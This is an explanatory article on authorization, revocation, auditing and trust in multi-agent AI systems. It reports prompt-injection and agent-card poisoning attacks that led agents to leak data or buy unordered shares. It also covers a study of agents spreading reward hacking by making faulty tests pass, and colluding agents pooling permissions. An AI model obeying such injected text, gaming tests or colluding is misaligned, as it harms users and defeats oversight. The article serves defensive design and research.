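When the report session closes, the firm's service revokes the tokens it issued, but the agents' copies don't change. *Provable Authority* (2026) points out that a valid signature and an unexpired date don't show whether a credential has been revoked since it was issued. A document store that checks only the signature and expiry date will keep accepting the revoked token.

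A permission can end by expiry or by revocation. With expiry, the issuer puts an end time in the token and later declines to renew it, without having to notify any service. With revocation, the issuer withdraws the token early, and must either notify every service that accepts it or have those services check with the issuer before they act. A service that checks tokens offline can enforce an end time but can't detect a revocation.

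Attackers can exploit tokens that nobody withdraws. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives the example of the August 2025 breach of Salesloft Drift, a chat product for sales teams. The attackers first got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June of that year. According to the Alliance, they needed only tokens and time, not malware or an unknown software flaw.

### The cost of a fast cutoff for 111 agents

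Suppose a lead agent hands work to 10 agents, and each of those hands work to 10 more, for a total of 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 agents. Suppose also that each agent makes one request a minute and renews its token on schedule, and that the authorization server stops all renewals as soon as the employee withdraws permission. The illustrative figures below are based on these assumptions and don't come from a real system.

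| | One-hour tokens | Five-minute tokens | Live check on every action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longest time an agent keeps access | 60 minutes | 5 minutes | Almost none |
| Average time, with renewals spread evenly | 30 minutes | 2.5 minutes | Almost none |
| Further requests, if all agents had just renewed | 6,660 | 555 | Only those already past the check |
| Renewals or checks per hour | 111 | 1,332 | 6,660 |

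Cutting a token's lifetime to a twelfth also cuts the exposure to a twelfth, but requires 12 times as many renewals. The number of live checks depends on how often agents act. An agent that makes one request a minute needs five times as many live checks as it would need renewals with five-minute tokens. An agent that acts only once every ten minutes would need a new five-minute token for each action anyway, so it would need no more live checks than renewals.

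*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) emphasises the delay that checks cause, because each one adds a trip over the network before the action can finish. The number of checks is probably not the main problem, since 6,660 an hour is fewer than two a second. If the service that answers the checks goes down, the document store can refuse all requests, which stops 111 agents from working, or accept them, which stops revocation from working.

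The table also applies only if no token outlives the one it came from. Attenuating Authorization Tokens enforce this rule, but *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and Lee, 2026) notes that ordinary token exchange doesn't require any lasting link between the token an agent hands in and the one it gets back. Suppose the three levels of agents belong to three companies, and each company's server checks the incoming token offline and issues a new one with a full lifetime. Just before the lead agent's five-minute token expires, an agent below it can exchange that token for a new five-minute token, and the next agent down can do the same just before that one expires. The last agent could then keep access for almost 15 minutes after the withdrawal, or almost three hours with one-hour tokens.

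Some systems do tie child credentials to their parents. In HashiCorp's Vault, a widely used store for passwords and tokens, revoking a parent token normally revokes its children too, except those created as "orphans" with no parent. Another design, Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, lets an agent's credential work only while its parent keeps sending proof that it is still active. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes this as a way to limit how long descendants' credentials can keep working after a revocation, if the design's assumptions about clocks and keys hold.

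Tokens also expire at a set time, whether or not the task is finished. A token may remain valid after the report has gone out, or expire halfway through the review. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that repeated requests push people toward broad standing approvals. Software should therefore handle routine renewals and check each time that the task is still open.

A firm can use different methods for different actions. *Provable Authority* sets a maximum age for each piece of evidence, based partly on the risk of the transaction. For the report task, a five-minute token seems good enough for reading tables, while the mail service should make a live check before sending anything to Alice. This would add one check per report instead of thousands per hour.

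### Agents with more than one source of authority

If the 111 agents form a simple tree and the lead agent cuts off one of the 10 below it, that agent and its own 10 lose access, 11 in all. Who should lose access is less clear when an agent takes work from several sources. Suppose the reviewing agent brought in the checking agent to check the draft's tables, and the firm's finance department separately hired the same checking agent to look at them. The firm then withdraws only the first handover.

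Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat such arrangements as a graph, in which each agent is a point and each handover is an arrow. An agent has access as long as at least one unbroken path leads to it from a root, a party that everyone accepts as a source of authority. If *G* is the graph and *e* is the withdrawn handover, the agents that should lose access are:

*T(e, G) = reach(G) − reach(G − e)*

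Here *reach(G)* is the set of agents with a path from a root. The formula takes the agents that had access before the cut and removes those that still have a path afterwards, which leaves the agents whose every path went through *e*. The checking agent isn't among them, because the finance department's path is intact.

Simpler rules would revoke too much or too little. Revoking everything below the cut would also stop the finance department's job, while revoking only within the firm's own systems would miss agents at other companies whose authority depended on the delegation that was cut.

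When several handovers are withdrawn at once, a program has to remove them all from the graph before looking for surviving paths. Suppose the firm cuts both of the checking agent's sources. If the program works out the effect of each cut separately on the original graph, it finds the other path intact each time and revokes nobody. In tests on random graphs with 39,991 sets of withdrawals, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. The mistake matters because an operator is most likely to cut many handovers together during an emergency.

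Liu, Yu and Jiang also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In 13 of them, at least one agent had more than one source of authority. Across 1,960 withdrawals, revoking everything below the cut gave the right result 35.7% of the time, and revoking within one organisation 49.0%. VERA was right every time, but its formula defines the right result, so the other rules' failures are more informative, although the researchers wrote the workflows themselves. They also examined the code of 28 open-source applications and found an agent with several sources in 31 of 47 graphs. This suggests that the situation is common, although the graphs show how the code connects agents, not who granted authority to whom.

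A service can check the result of a revocation itself. The issuer sends a signed path for each agent that keeps access. For each agent that loses access, the agent's own operator has signed a complete list of the handovers the agent accepted, so a dishonest issuer can't make an agent look cut off by leaving one out. Checking this proof for 2,000 agents took about half a second, and a service does it once per revocation rather than for every action.

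Keeping access through a second path is right if the two grants are independent and the firm revoked the first for a reason that concerns only that job, such as the review being finished. It is dangerous if the firm no longer trusts the agent. An agent whose key was stolen is just as harmful on the finance department's job, so the firm should revoke the agent itself and its authority from every source. Liu, Yu and Jiang accept that this broader revocation suits a compromised key. A compromised agent could also prepare for discovery by persuading another agent to delegate to it, in which case the second path exists only because of the attack. If a policy requires two approvals, losing one should end access, which calls for a different formula.

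Even an honest agent can confuse the two grants. The checking agent is still allowed to read the tables for the finance department, and nothing in the graph stops it from using what it reads to finish the cancelled review. Separate tokens for each task would at least make that visible in the store's log.

VERA determines who should lose access but doesn't send out the revocations. To allow for requests made before access ends, Liu, Yu and Jiang suggest a budget of *v(TTL + δ)* operations, where *v* is the request rate, *TTL* is the token's lifetime and *δ* is the time the revocation takes to arrive. The 111 agents together make 111 requests a minute. With five-minute tokens and a 30-second delay, they could make about 611 more requests, compared with 555 if the revocation arrived instantly.

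### Effects that outlast a permission

Revocation takes effect at the next check, so anything that has already passed its last check continues. Suppose that when the employee cancels the review at 14:20, the checking agent has an open connection for receiving updates, a message to Alice is waiting in the mail service's queue, another agent is halfway through a calculation, and the reviewing agent has a saved copy of the tables.

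In A2A, a client can receive updates on a task as a stream. If the server checks permission only when the stream opens, the client keeps receiving updates after 14:20. Lotfi and colleagues list this leakage through streams after revocation among the 11 weaknesses they confirmed in the protocol. They confirmed this one by manual review, and built formal models of only three others. A server could prevent the leak by closing an agent's streams when its permission ends, or by checking permission again before each update. AGNTCY observes that the A2A specification explicitly leaves undefined how anyone revokes a permission granted in the middle of a task.

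Zhou and Zhang recommend recording which version of the grant authorised the queued message and checking whether that grant still stands. The mail service would have to make this check just before sending. Once the message has gone to an outside service, revoking the agent's credential doesn't cancel it, and only that service can stop it, if it offers cancellation.

The agent that is still calculating needs an instruction to stop, and its enforcement point should block its next action in case the agent ignores it. The reviewing agent keeps its saved tables and any draft it received before leaving a session, and only controls on the copies themselves can restrict their use. If the report has already reached Alice or Bob, nothing can recall it.

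### One budget and many spenders

Agents can exceed a shared budget even when nobody revokes anything and each agent stays within its own limit. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves that independent checks can't prevent this. For example, if two agents share a budget of 10, each can find that it has spent nothing and then spend 6, for a total of 12. More checking between the agents doesn't help unless something tracks their total spending.

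There are two ways to keep the agents' combined spending within the budget. A central ledger can approve each expense against the total, or the owner can divide the budget into quotas that add up to it. Quotas, which MAGIQ uses for messages, need no coordination, but one agent can't use what another has left over. A ledger avoids this waste, but every expense has to wait for its approval. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents built on language models exceeded their budgets.

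The ledger also needs a rule for expenses whose outcome is unknown. Suppose an agent reserves money for a data purchase, sends the order, and gets no reply. The seller may have completed the order. Revoking the agent's permission would block a second attempt but wouldn't show whether the first succeeded. If the ledger releases the money, another agent may spend it again. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) therefore keeps the reservation charged until the outcome is clear. If it never becomes clear, the system can treat the money as spent. This is safe, but a few orders without replies can make much of a small budget unavailable.

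Restarting an agent can make a system overcount the money left in a budget. If an agent crashes and its replacement starts under a new identity, both identities may refer to the same remaining allowance, and a system that adds their allowances together counts it twice. The same error can occur when one reviewer collects the results of two branches that drew on a single allowance.

Ordinary software gives each order a fixed identifier so the seller can recognise a duplicate. Zhou and Zhang point out that this method works less well with agents. After a timeout, an agent may rethink the task, split the order in two or try another seller, and the new request has a new identifier. The ledger can still limit the damage if it keeps counting the first reservation against the budget, because the second order must then fit within what is left.

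### Signing what an agent released

Some effects can't be undone, so the firm also needs to find out who caused them. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, by two of VERA's designers (Liu and Yu, 2026), describes a system built to determine, after an incident, which company's system released a given output and whether both companies agreed to the handover that led to it.

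The software that hosts the agent calculates a fingerprint of each output and signs it along with the company's name, the time, an expiry date, the agent's place in the chain and a unique number. The language model never holds the signing key and can't fill in these fields. If someone later shows the firm review comments, the firm can recalculate the fingerprint to check whether the reviewing company's system released exactly that text.

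For the second question, Liu and Yu compared three ways to record a handover of work between companies. In the two simpler designs, only the receiving company signs the link to the agent above it. A thief with that company's key could therefore falsely claim that the sending company had commissioned harmful work. In the third design, both companies must sign a statement that covers the fingerprint of the earlier record and the whole of the new one, so the thief would need both companies' keys. None of the designs stops a thief with a company's key from rewriting that company's internal records.

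The firm also can't use its signature to give permission in advance, because the new record includes the output's fingerprint and so the output must exist before the firm can sign. If the firm refuses, the output won't have a valid record, but the other agent will already have done the work.

Liu and Yu tested the system in several ways:

- They submitted 27,000 manipulated records, such as chains with an agent missing from the middle, and the three designs rejected all of them. This shows that the software follows its rules on the attacks they had thought of.
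- They ran 30 tasks in which one agent found another through its A2A card, and the second agent called an MCP tool and wrote an answer with a small local model. All 30 records with two signatures passed. A forged claim made with only the receiving company's key also failed, whereas the simpler design accepted it.
- They ran 1,000 handovers between machines in three Amazon data-centre zones. All the records passed, and checking one took about 5 milliseconds on average.

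Average time across the 30 tasks rose 5.5%, from 770.8 to 813.1 milliseconds. That comparison is rough, because the simpler design averaged 826.2 milliseconds despite doing less work, so ordinary variation was about as large as the effect. The direct measurements are better evidence. Creating the record took 11.6 milliseconds and checking it took 16.7, while the model took 681.3 to write its answer. All the services ran on one computer, so the test did not include the delays between real companies.

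A valid signature shows where an output came from, but not whether the agent behaved well. If the reviewing agent follows a hidden instruction and writes "also send this to Bob" in its comments, the hosting software signs those comments as usual. The record then proves that the reviewing company's system released the sentence, but not whether the company intended it or whether the instruction was hidden in a draft that the firm itself had sent. Liu and Yu say their system doesn't detect or prevent prompt injection, but it lets the firm identify which company to ask and which handover to revoke. Even this depends on trustworthy hosting software, since a company that controls the software could sign something its agent never wrote.

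### An audit trail across companies

Besides signed outputs, an investigator needs to know what the employee asked for, what each agent did, and which permissions were valid at the time. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes four kinds of record, all of which carry the same task identifier.

| Record | What it captures | Example from the report task |
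| --- | --- | --- |
| Interaction | Requests, answers and approvals | The employee asks for the report |
| Action | An operation, at the point where it takes effect | The store opens the table on page 14 |
| Delegation | Authority passing from one party to another | The reviewing agent gives the checking agent pages 12 to 18 |
| Authorization transition | A permission starting, changing or ending | The employee cancels the review at 14:20 |

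The last kind of record connects tracing with revocation. An auditor who puts these records in order can work out which permissions were valid at any moment, and so whether the checking agent opened a table before or after the cancellation.

Each participant records its own part, and services record the request they received rather than the agent's description of it. Kühlewind and Birkholz want an independent party to keep the records, because anyone who distrusts an agent's operator won't trust the agent's records of itself. For important records, they add a public or shared log whose entries can't be changed once added. The log issues a receipt for each record, so nobody can later deny that the record existed. Their September version also lets each agent's operator keep its own store and exchange records with the other side, which is simpler but requires more trust.

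The architecture doesn't help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if all the operators collude. It is also at an early stage. Its field names are placeholders, and the draft has no formal standing at the IETF. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested an IETF session that might have led to a working group, but the request was declined on 6 July. A new version of the draft came out two months later, so work is continuing without a working group.

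### Privacy in a full trace

At one request a minute each, the 111 agents would produce 53,280 action records in an eight-hour day, all linked to one employee's task. These records can show what the employee asked for, when they gave approval and what they changed their mind about. The action records may also contain data about people in the 40 source records, who never chose to use an agent and probably don't know that one is reading about them.

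Like a lasting agent ID, the shared identifier lets services track the people behind the requests. An outside company can also use it to learn roughly how large a project is and who worked on it earlier.

Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest several ways to limit this. The shared log can hold only a fingerprint of each conversation, while the text stays with the company. Each service can get a different identifier for the same task, or an encrypted one that only a chosen auditor can read. The draft's May version says a firm could also replace the names in the chain with a meaningless identifier whenever a request leaves its systems, and keep the key to it in its own records.

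These measures reduce the exposure but don't remove it. Anyone who can read the log can see that something happened at a certain time, even if the entry contains only a fingerprint. Fingerprints of short messages are also easy to reverse by guessing. If the only possible answers are "approve" and "refuse", anyone can calculate both fingerprints and compare them with the one in the log, unless the record includes a random value that the firm keeps secret.

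Recording everything in full seems hard to justify for a task like the report. The firm could keep lasting records of deliveries, permission changes and handovers between companies, the events most likely to matter in a dispute. It could keep the text of prompts and drafts inside its own systems and delete it after a set period. The length of that period matters, because a fingerprint can't show what a text said once the text is gone. If the firm deletes the review comments after 90 days and a customer complains in the fourth month, it will have a valid signature but no way to show what the reviewing agent wrote.

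## What can go wrong when every credential is valid?

Suppose the reviewing agent has a valid certificate and a narrow token, but its comments falsely state that the firm's finance director has already approved the report for release. The message is correctly signed and breaks no protocol rule. If the firm's agent believes the claim, it may skip the approval and send the report to Alice, which its own token permits. Bucci, Caballero and Karp, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, call this "the valid request made for an invalid reason".

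### Misleading messages from a known partner

In October 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that a remote agent can use an open A2A session to mislead the agent that gave it a task. Both agents remember the conversation, so the remote agent can work gradually and adapt to the replies. In the demonstrations, a financial assistant asked a malicious research assistant for market news. In one case the financial assistant disclosed its private conversation history, and in another it bought shares that its user hadn't ordered. In most products the user would have seen only the final answer.

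Unit 42 doesn't consider this a flaw in A2A, because any protocol in which agents remember a conversation is exposed in the same way. The team had not seen the technique in real attacks and expects less risk where one administrator controls all the agents.

Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (March 2026) shows that the misleading text can also arrive before any conversation starts, through A2A's Agent Cards. If the firm's software puts a card's text directly into the model's input, the model may treat part of it as an instruction. In Keysight's test, a hotel-booking agent published a card with a hidden instruction. The user's agent read the card and sent the user's personal details to an outside address, using only tools it was allowed to use. A signature on the card would not have helped, because the publisher did write the text.

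*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that language models are easy to mislead in this way because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever prompts them. An agent that lacks a permission can therefore ask an agent that has it to act on its behalf. This is Hardy's confused deputy problem, except that the deputy takes requests in ordinary language.

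Unit 42 thinks the best defence is to require a person to approve sensitive actions through a channel the model can't influence. It also suggests signing cards, showing users what their agents are doing, and ending a session when the partner's requests drift from the original task. The drift check seems weaker than human approval, because a false statement such as "The finance director has approved this report" can stay on topic. Keysight's analysis implies that software should keep card text strictly apart from instructions. This is sensible, but the model still has to read a description to choose a partner. Neither company measured how well its defences work.

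### From a false message to a wrong decision

Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Canary-Mas*, measured how often such a message changes the result of a task. They wrote 975 pairs of tasks in healthcare, finance, logistics, research and travel. Both tasks in a pair have the same goal, agents, tools and starting data, and differ in one thing that a single participant controls, such as its description of itself. That participant has valid credentials and ordinary privileges. The team sorted the risks into five classes:

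| Class | What goes wrong | How it could look in the report task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity binding | The wrong participant gets a role | An agent with an attractive profile becomes the reviewer |
| Capability integrity | An agent's abilities differ from its claims | The reviewer says it can check arithmetic, but can't |
| Routing authorization | Work goes to a party that shouldn't have it | A second company receives the draft |
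| Content authority | A piece of text gains the force of a decision | "Approved" in a comment counts as approval |
| Object validity | Something genuine turns up in the wrong place or too late | Last month's approval releases this month's report |

The team ran the tasks with three models on A2A and two other protocols. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) lets agents find one another without a central directory. The Bot Coordination Service (BCS), which routes everything through a central service, comes from Ant Group, where several of the researchers work. The team counted an attack as a local success if it caused the intended deviation in the protocol, such as getting the wrong agent chosen, and then checked how many local successes went on to harm the task. The ranges below cover the averages for the three models.

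| Protocol | Attacks that succeeded locally | Local successes that harmed the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A2A | 97.6–99.9% | 82.8–85.5% |
| ANP | 87.3–91.6% | 62.8–81.4% |
| BCS | 72.2–90.5% | 82.0–97.0% |

The results differ widely between classes, which the averages don't show. On ANP with the model GLM-5.2, 97.3% of content attacks succeeded locally, but only 7.1% of those harmed the task, or roughly 7% of all attempts. Routing attacks succeeded locally only 66.7% of the time, but every success harmed the task. A content attack that succeeds locally has done little more than deliver its text. Later agents could still ask for evidence, and on ANP they usually did. Once a message has gone to the wrong recipient, a later agent has much less chance to correct the error.

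The researchers also built a guard that checks whether a message has the authority for how an agent wants to use it. For example, the guard may let the agent read a result as data but not treat it as approval. In the finance tasks with one model, local success fell from 86.1% to 53.8%, and the share of those successes that did harm fell from 65.5% to 31.2%. Multiplying these averages suggests that the share of attempts that did harm fell from roughly 56% to 17%. The share of task pairs that finished fell from about 99.8% to 95.1%, and to 76.7% for capability attacks on BCS.

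That is a useful reduction, but a firm could hardly rely on a guard that lets through one attack in six. The tasks were also invented, and the same model ran the agents and judged ambiguous outcomes, so the judge may share the agents' mistakes. The study excludes collusion between agents.

It also shows why such incidents are hard to investigate. A model using the protocols' own logs identified the responsible agent with an average F1 score of 29.7%. The score rose to 95.5% when the model had records linking the choice of an agent to what that agent sent, who used it and what changed as a result.

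### How cheating spread through a team

Agents can also lead one another to misbehave when there is no attacker. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade special treatment of the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

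When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier code, where entries that had passed the tests were labeled "accepted". Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

The label strongly affected copying, which fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, though, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Agents seem to have learned both that cheating was tolerated and how to do it.

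Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This is weaker evidence of copying than the experiments with labels, because some problems may be easier to cheat on, which would produce both more cheaters and more agents with cheating neighbours. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

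The results also depend on the model. Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model Vaid tested, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the Opus 5.5 result does not show that Claude models in general are immune.

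No identity or scope check would have stopped the cheating. Every agent was a genuine member of its team, and cheating agents wrote and submitted files just as honest ones did. A narrower token could have prevented agents from editing the tests, but not from writing bad code in their own files. The only automatic check on the content was the faulty test, which rewarded the wrong behaviour.

The same thing could happen in the report task. Suppose 20 agents each review two pages, and an automatic check compares every total with an outdated template. One agent changes a correct total to match the template, and the session marks the page as accepted. The other agents can also propose corrections, and they now have an example to follow.

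Session design can make this less likely. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Warnings from honest agents should also go out before that point. When a warning named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one already labelled as accepted in the record. In a separate experiment with unlabelled work, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

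Starting a new agent for each task may also help. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% among agents whose first problem had an empty record.

The simplest measure for the report task is probably to prevent reviewing agents from reading one another's work, since each needs only its own pages. They could then no longer learn from good examples, and a misleading coordinator could still influence all of them. Vaid hasn't tested whether removing rejected work from the record stops cheating from spreading, but this is worth trying because 59 agents cheated after seeing rejected cheats.

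### One agent reads, another sends

Cooperation also weakens the protection that comes from dividing permissions between agents. Suppose the firm's agent starts with token *T₀*, which permits both reading confidential records and sending mail outside the firm. It gives one agent a token *Tᵣ* for reading and another a token *Tₛ* for sending. Both tokens obey the subset rule, so everything the two agents may do together also lies within the first token:

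*C(Tᵣ) ∪ C(Tₛ) ⊆ C(T₀)*

*GUARDTs* (2026) proves a stronger version of this for shared data, where colluding agents may pool their permissions by passing them to one another. Every permission they pass on can be traced to one that an honest party gave to a member of the group, and is no wider than the original.

This limit doesn't help if the firm divided the permissions to keep reading and sending apart. The reading agent can open a record and copy the text into a message to the sending agent, which mails it to Bob. Each agent has used only the permissions its token grants, and the sending agent may not know that the text is confidential.

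The agents don't need to share credentials to combine their permissions, either. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* notes that parties barred from sharing credentials can still make requests for one another. If 100 agents may read the records and 10 others may send mail, 1,000 pairs could leak a record, and there are more routes if other agents can relay messages. Miller and colleagues addressed this problem in capability systems by controlling who can reach whom, and the same approach applies here. If no path leads from an agent that reads the records to one that sends mail, the two can't combine their permissions.

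*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to find such combinations by listing, for each outcome, the smallest groups of principals that can bring it about. Here the outcome is a leaked record, and the only such group is the reading agent and the sending agent. A second reading agent would make the leak easier by creating another group. If each delivery needed a reviewer's approval, the group would grow to three and the leak would be harder. Adding an agent can therefore increase or reduce the danger, depending on whether the others can cause the leak without it.

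They applied this method to three coding agents and 599 possible outcomes. In OpenAI's Codex, switching from approval for risky steps to full access only raised the number of outcomes the system could bring about from 597 to 599. But the share of outcomes that the main agent could bring about alone rose from 53% to 100%.

A group's size doesn't show how independent its members are. Copies of one model may all follow the same hidden instruction, and Vaid's results are another reason not to assume independence, because one agent may go wrong as a result of another going wrong.

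Harmless answers can also add up to a confidential one. Suppose one agent may publish the average salary of a department's ten employees, €50,000, and another may publish the average without the director, €45,000. Anyone with both figures can calculate the director's salary:

*10 × 50,000 − 9 × 45,000 = €95,000*

*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows that limiting what each agent in a sequence leaks isn't enough to limit what the whole sequence leaks. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) tested two defences. Having each agent consider what an adversary might infer reduced leaks, but made agents noticeably less useful. Having the agents consult one another before answering gave a better balance between privacy and usefulness.

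### Following the data

If every agent's actions pass through one monitor, it can catch combinations that separate checks miss. Muruaga's rule on forbidden pairs works this way, but it also stops agents that never saw the confidential record, and it covers only one session.

Information-flow control attaches the rule to the data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes access control as a gate that allows or denies access, whereas information-flow control tracks data after it passes through the gate. The record store would label each record "internal". Anything an agent wrote after reading the record would get the same label, and so would the work of any agent that received the text. The mail service would refuse to send internal material outside the firm. The reading agent could still pass the record to the sending agent, but the sending agent couldn't mail it to Bob. An agent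 that never received the text could keep sending mail.

The approved report also comes from internal records, so the mail service would refuse to send it to Alice. Sending it requires declassification, which means removing the label for this text and this recipient. The firm could leave that decision to the employee or to a program that checks the report against fixed rules. The firm's agent shouldn't decide alone, because it may already have followed a hidden instruction. *SafeFlow* (2026) similarly lets a language model point out relevant evidence but not authorise a release by itself.

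Labels also spread too easily. When a model reads several texts, software can't reliably tell which of them influenced the answer, so it has to attach all their labels to the answer. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) warns that eventually every piece of data may carry every label, which would make the labels useless.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how sensitive labels spread in tasks of 20 tool calls, counting the calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents reduced the spread, as did using more agents with direct links between them. But the number of links to monitor grows quickly, from 10 for five fully connected agents to 190 for 20. Labels spread even when every agent had exactly the links its task required,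 so Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need declassification.

Passing everything through a central agent made the problem worse, because that agent picked up labels and spread them. With five working agents and four sensitive calls, this raised the affected share by about 5 percentage points. A coordinator is useful for deciding what each reviewing agent sees, but ordinary software could relay the messages so that no model has to read them all. The simulation contained no language models, so the exact figures may not carry over to real agents.

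Labels can also get lost, even in systems built to track them. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested tracking systems on 30 flows between sessions or agents. FIDES found 5, while NeuroTaint, which the paper proposes, found 28. However, NeuroTaint also raised a false alarm in all 14 control cases with several sources or overlapping topics.

### Permissions still limit the damage

None of this makes permissions less worthwhile. Training models to resist manipulation helps, but not reliably enough. Muruaga cites a test with 272,000 attacks in which all 13 leading models complied at least occasionally, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Even at 0.5%, an agent that faced 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of giving in at least once:

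*1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63*

A permission enforced outside the model doesn't depend on those odds. If the mail service accepts only deliveries to Alice, the firm's agent can't send the report to Bob, however convincing the reviewing agent's message was. In Muruaga's tests with a simulated compromised model, no attempt to send data or money to an attacker succeeded. If none of the agents can reach the payroll, they also can't leak it by pooling their permissions.

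A firm can therefore choose an agent's permissions by considering the worst the agent could do with them. An agent that can read 40 records and make one delivery to Alice could send her a false report or the confidential records themselves. If Alice would only read the report, the firm might accept the risk of a false one and send a correction afterwards. If she would release a payment based on it, someone should check the figures first.

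## How open should a system be to agents from outside?

A firm can work out the worst its own agents could do, because it knows what they can reach. It knows much less about an agent that another company runs, so it also has to decide which outside agents may deal with its own at all. Most arrangements resemble one of four designs:

- In a closed system, one operator runs every agent and no outside agent can make contact.
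- With a gateway, agents can deal with outsiders, but only through a component that applies one set of rules to every contact.
- In a federation, named organisations agree to accept one another's agents.
- With open contact, any agent that uses the protocol may approach any other. The recipient can still refuse, as Amazon did with Meta's shopping agent Muse.

| | Closed system | Gateway | Federation | Open contact |
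| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who vouches for identity | The operator | The gateway's operator, or a service it relies on | Each member, for its own agents | Any issuer the recipient accepts, or only the agent itself |
| Who defines scopes | The operator | The gateway's operator, for everything that crosses | The members, by agreement | Each service, for itself |
| How fast access can end | Within seconds or minutes, and the operator can stop the agent too | At once for new traffic through the gateway | As fast as the slowest member acts on the notice | At once at one service, but perhaps never at the others |
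| What the firm can observe | Every action, and often the model's written reasoning | Whatever passes through the gateway | Its own side, and any logs the partners share | Its own side |
| What work becomes possible | Tasks that the firm's own agents can do | Tasks that need approved outside services | Regular work between known companies | One-off work with agents nobody at the firm has heard of |

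The speeds in the table apply to access, not to data that a partner has already received. A firm can also combine designs, for example by running a gateway that admits only members of a federation.

### The report task in a closed and an open system

In a closed system, the firm runs the reviewing agent itself. Both agents get their tokens from the firm's authorization server, the analysis runs on the firm's machines, and the draft stays in the firm's document store. The report leaves through the mail service, which accepts one delivery to Alice. If something looks wrong at 14:20, the firm can revoke the tokens, stop both agents and read a full log of both agents' actions.

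The drawback for the firm is a weaker review. Its reviewing agent may run on the same model as the agent that wrote the draft, and would then probably miss some of the same mistakes. If the report depends on a point of Portuguese tax law and the firm has no agent with expertise in the subject, nobody checks that point.

In an open system, the firm's agent searches a public catalogue, finds an agent that advertises Portuguese tax reviews, and sends it the draft. The firm may get useful comments within minutes from a company it has no contract with. But it doesn't know whether that company's agent showed the draft to others, and revoking the agent's token won't retrieve any copy it kept.

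The most reliable protection in the open system is to send less. The firm could remove its own name, replace each customer's name with a number, and send only the two tables that raise the tax question. The reviewer would have less to leak, but would miss any mistake that shows up only when someone compares the tables with the text.

### What a common standard saves

Suppose *N* companies want reviews and *M* companies offer them. If each pair builds its own connection, they need *N × M* connections. If everyone uses the same protocol, each company builds one connection to the standard, for a total of *N + M*. The saving is:

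*N × M − (N + M) = (N − 1)(M − 1) − 1*

With two companies on each side, no connections are saved. With 20 customers and 30 reviewers, 50 connections replace 600, a saving of 550. A thirty-first reviewer would have to build one connection instead of 20.

Developers already complain about this burden. According to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), Suhas Nandakumar told a July meeting that dozens of agent frameworks each carry messages in their own way, and he called the custom code needed to connect them an "n-squared" problem. The Model Context Protocol's *Agents Charter* likewise says that delegation between agent-backed systems is left to ad hoc conventions.

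A standard also makes it easier to replace a supplier. If the reviewing company doubles its prices or has an outage, the firm can send the next draft elsewhere. However, the new reviewer has to start without the conversation history and whatever the old one has learned about the firm's reports, because the old reviewer keeps both.

Using a standard protocol has mixed effects on security. Nandakumar also mentioned security gaps from "ambient keys", which hand-built connections tend to use, and 600 separate connections are much harder to review than one protocol. But a gap in the protocol affects everyone who implements it correctly, as Lotfi and colleagues showed with A2A. The standard still seems less risky, since its maintainers can fix a gap once for everyone.

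However, the formula counts connections, not decisions about trust. With open contact, each of the 20 customers still has to decide for itself whether to show its draft to each of the 30 reviewers, which makes 600 decisions. A federation can reduce this work too, because each company joins once and the members rely on a common admission check.

### The IETF's dispute over agentproto

*A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (April 2025) described the lack of a standard way for agents to communicate with outside tools and data as a major obstacle. MCP and A2A have since filled much of that gap, but Sarker and colleagues argue in a draft (July 2026) that neither defines how agents find each other across organisations or verify a delegation chain.

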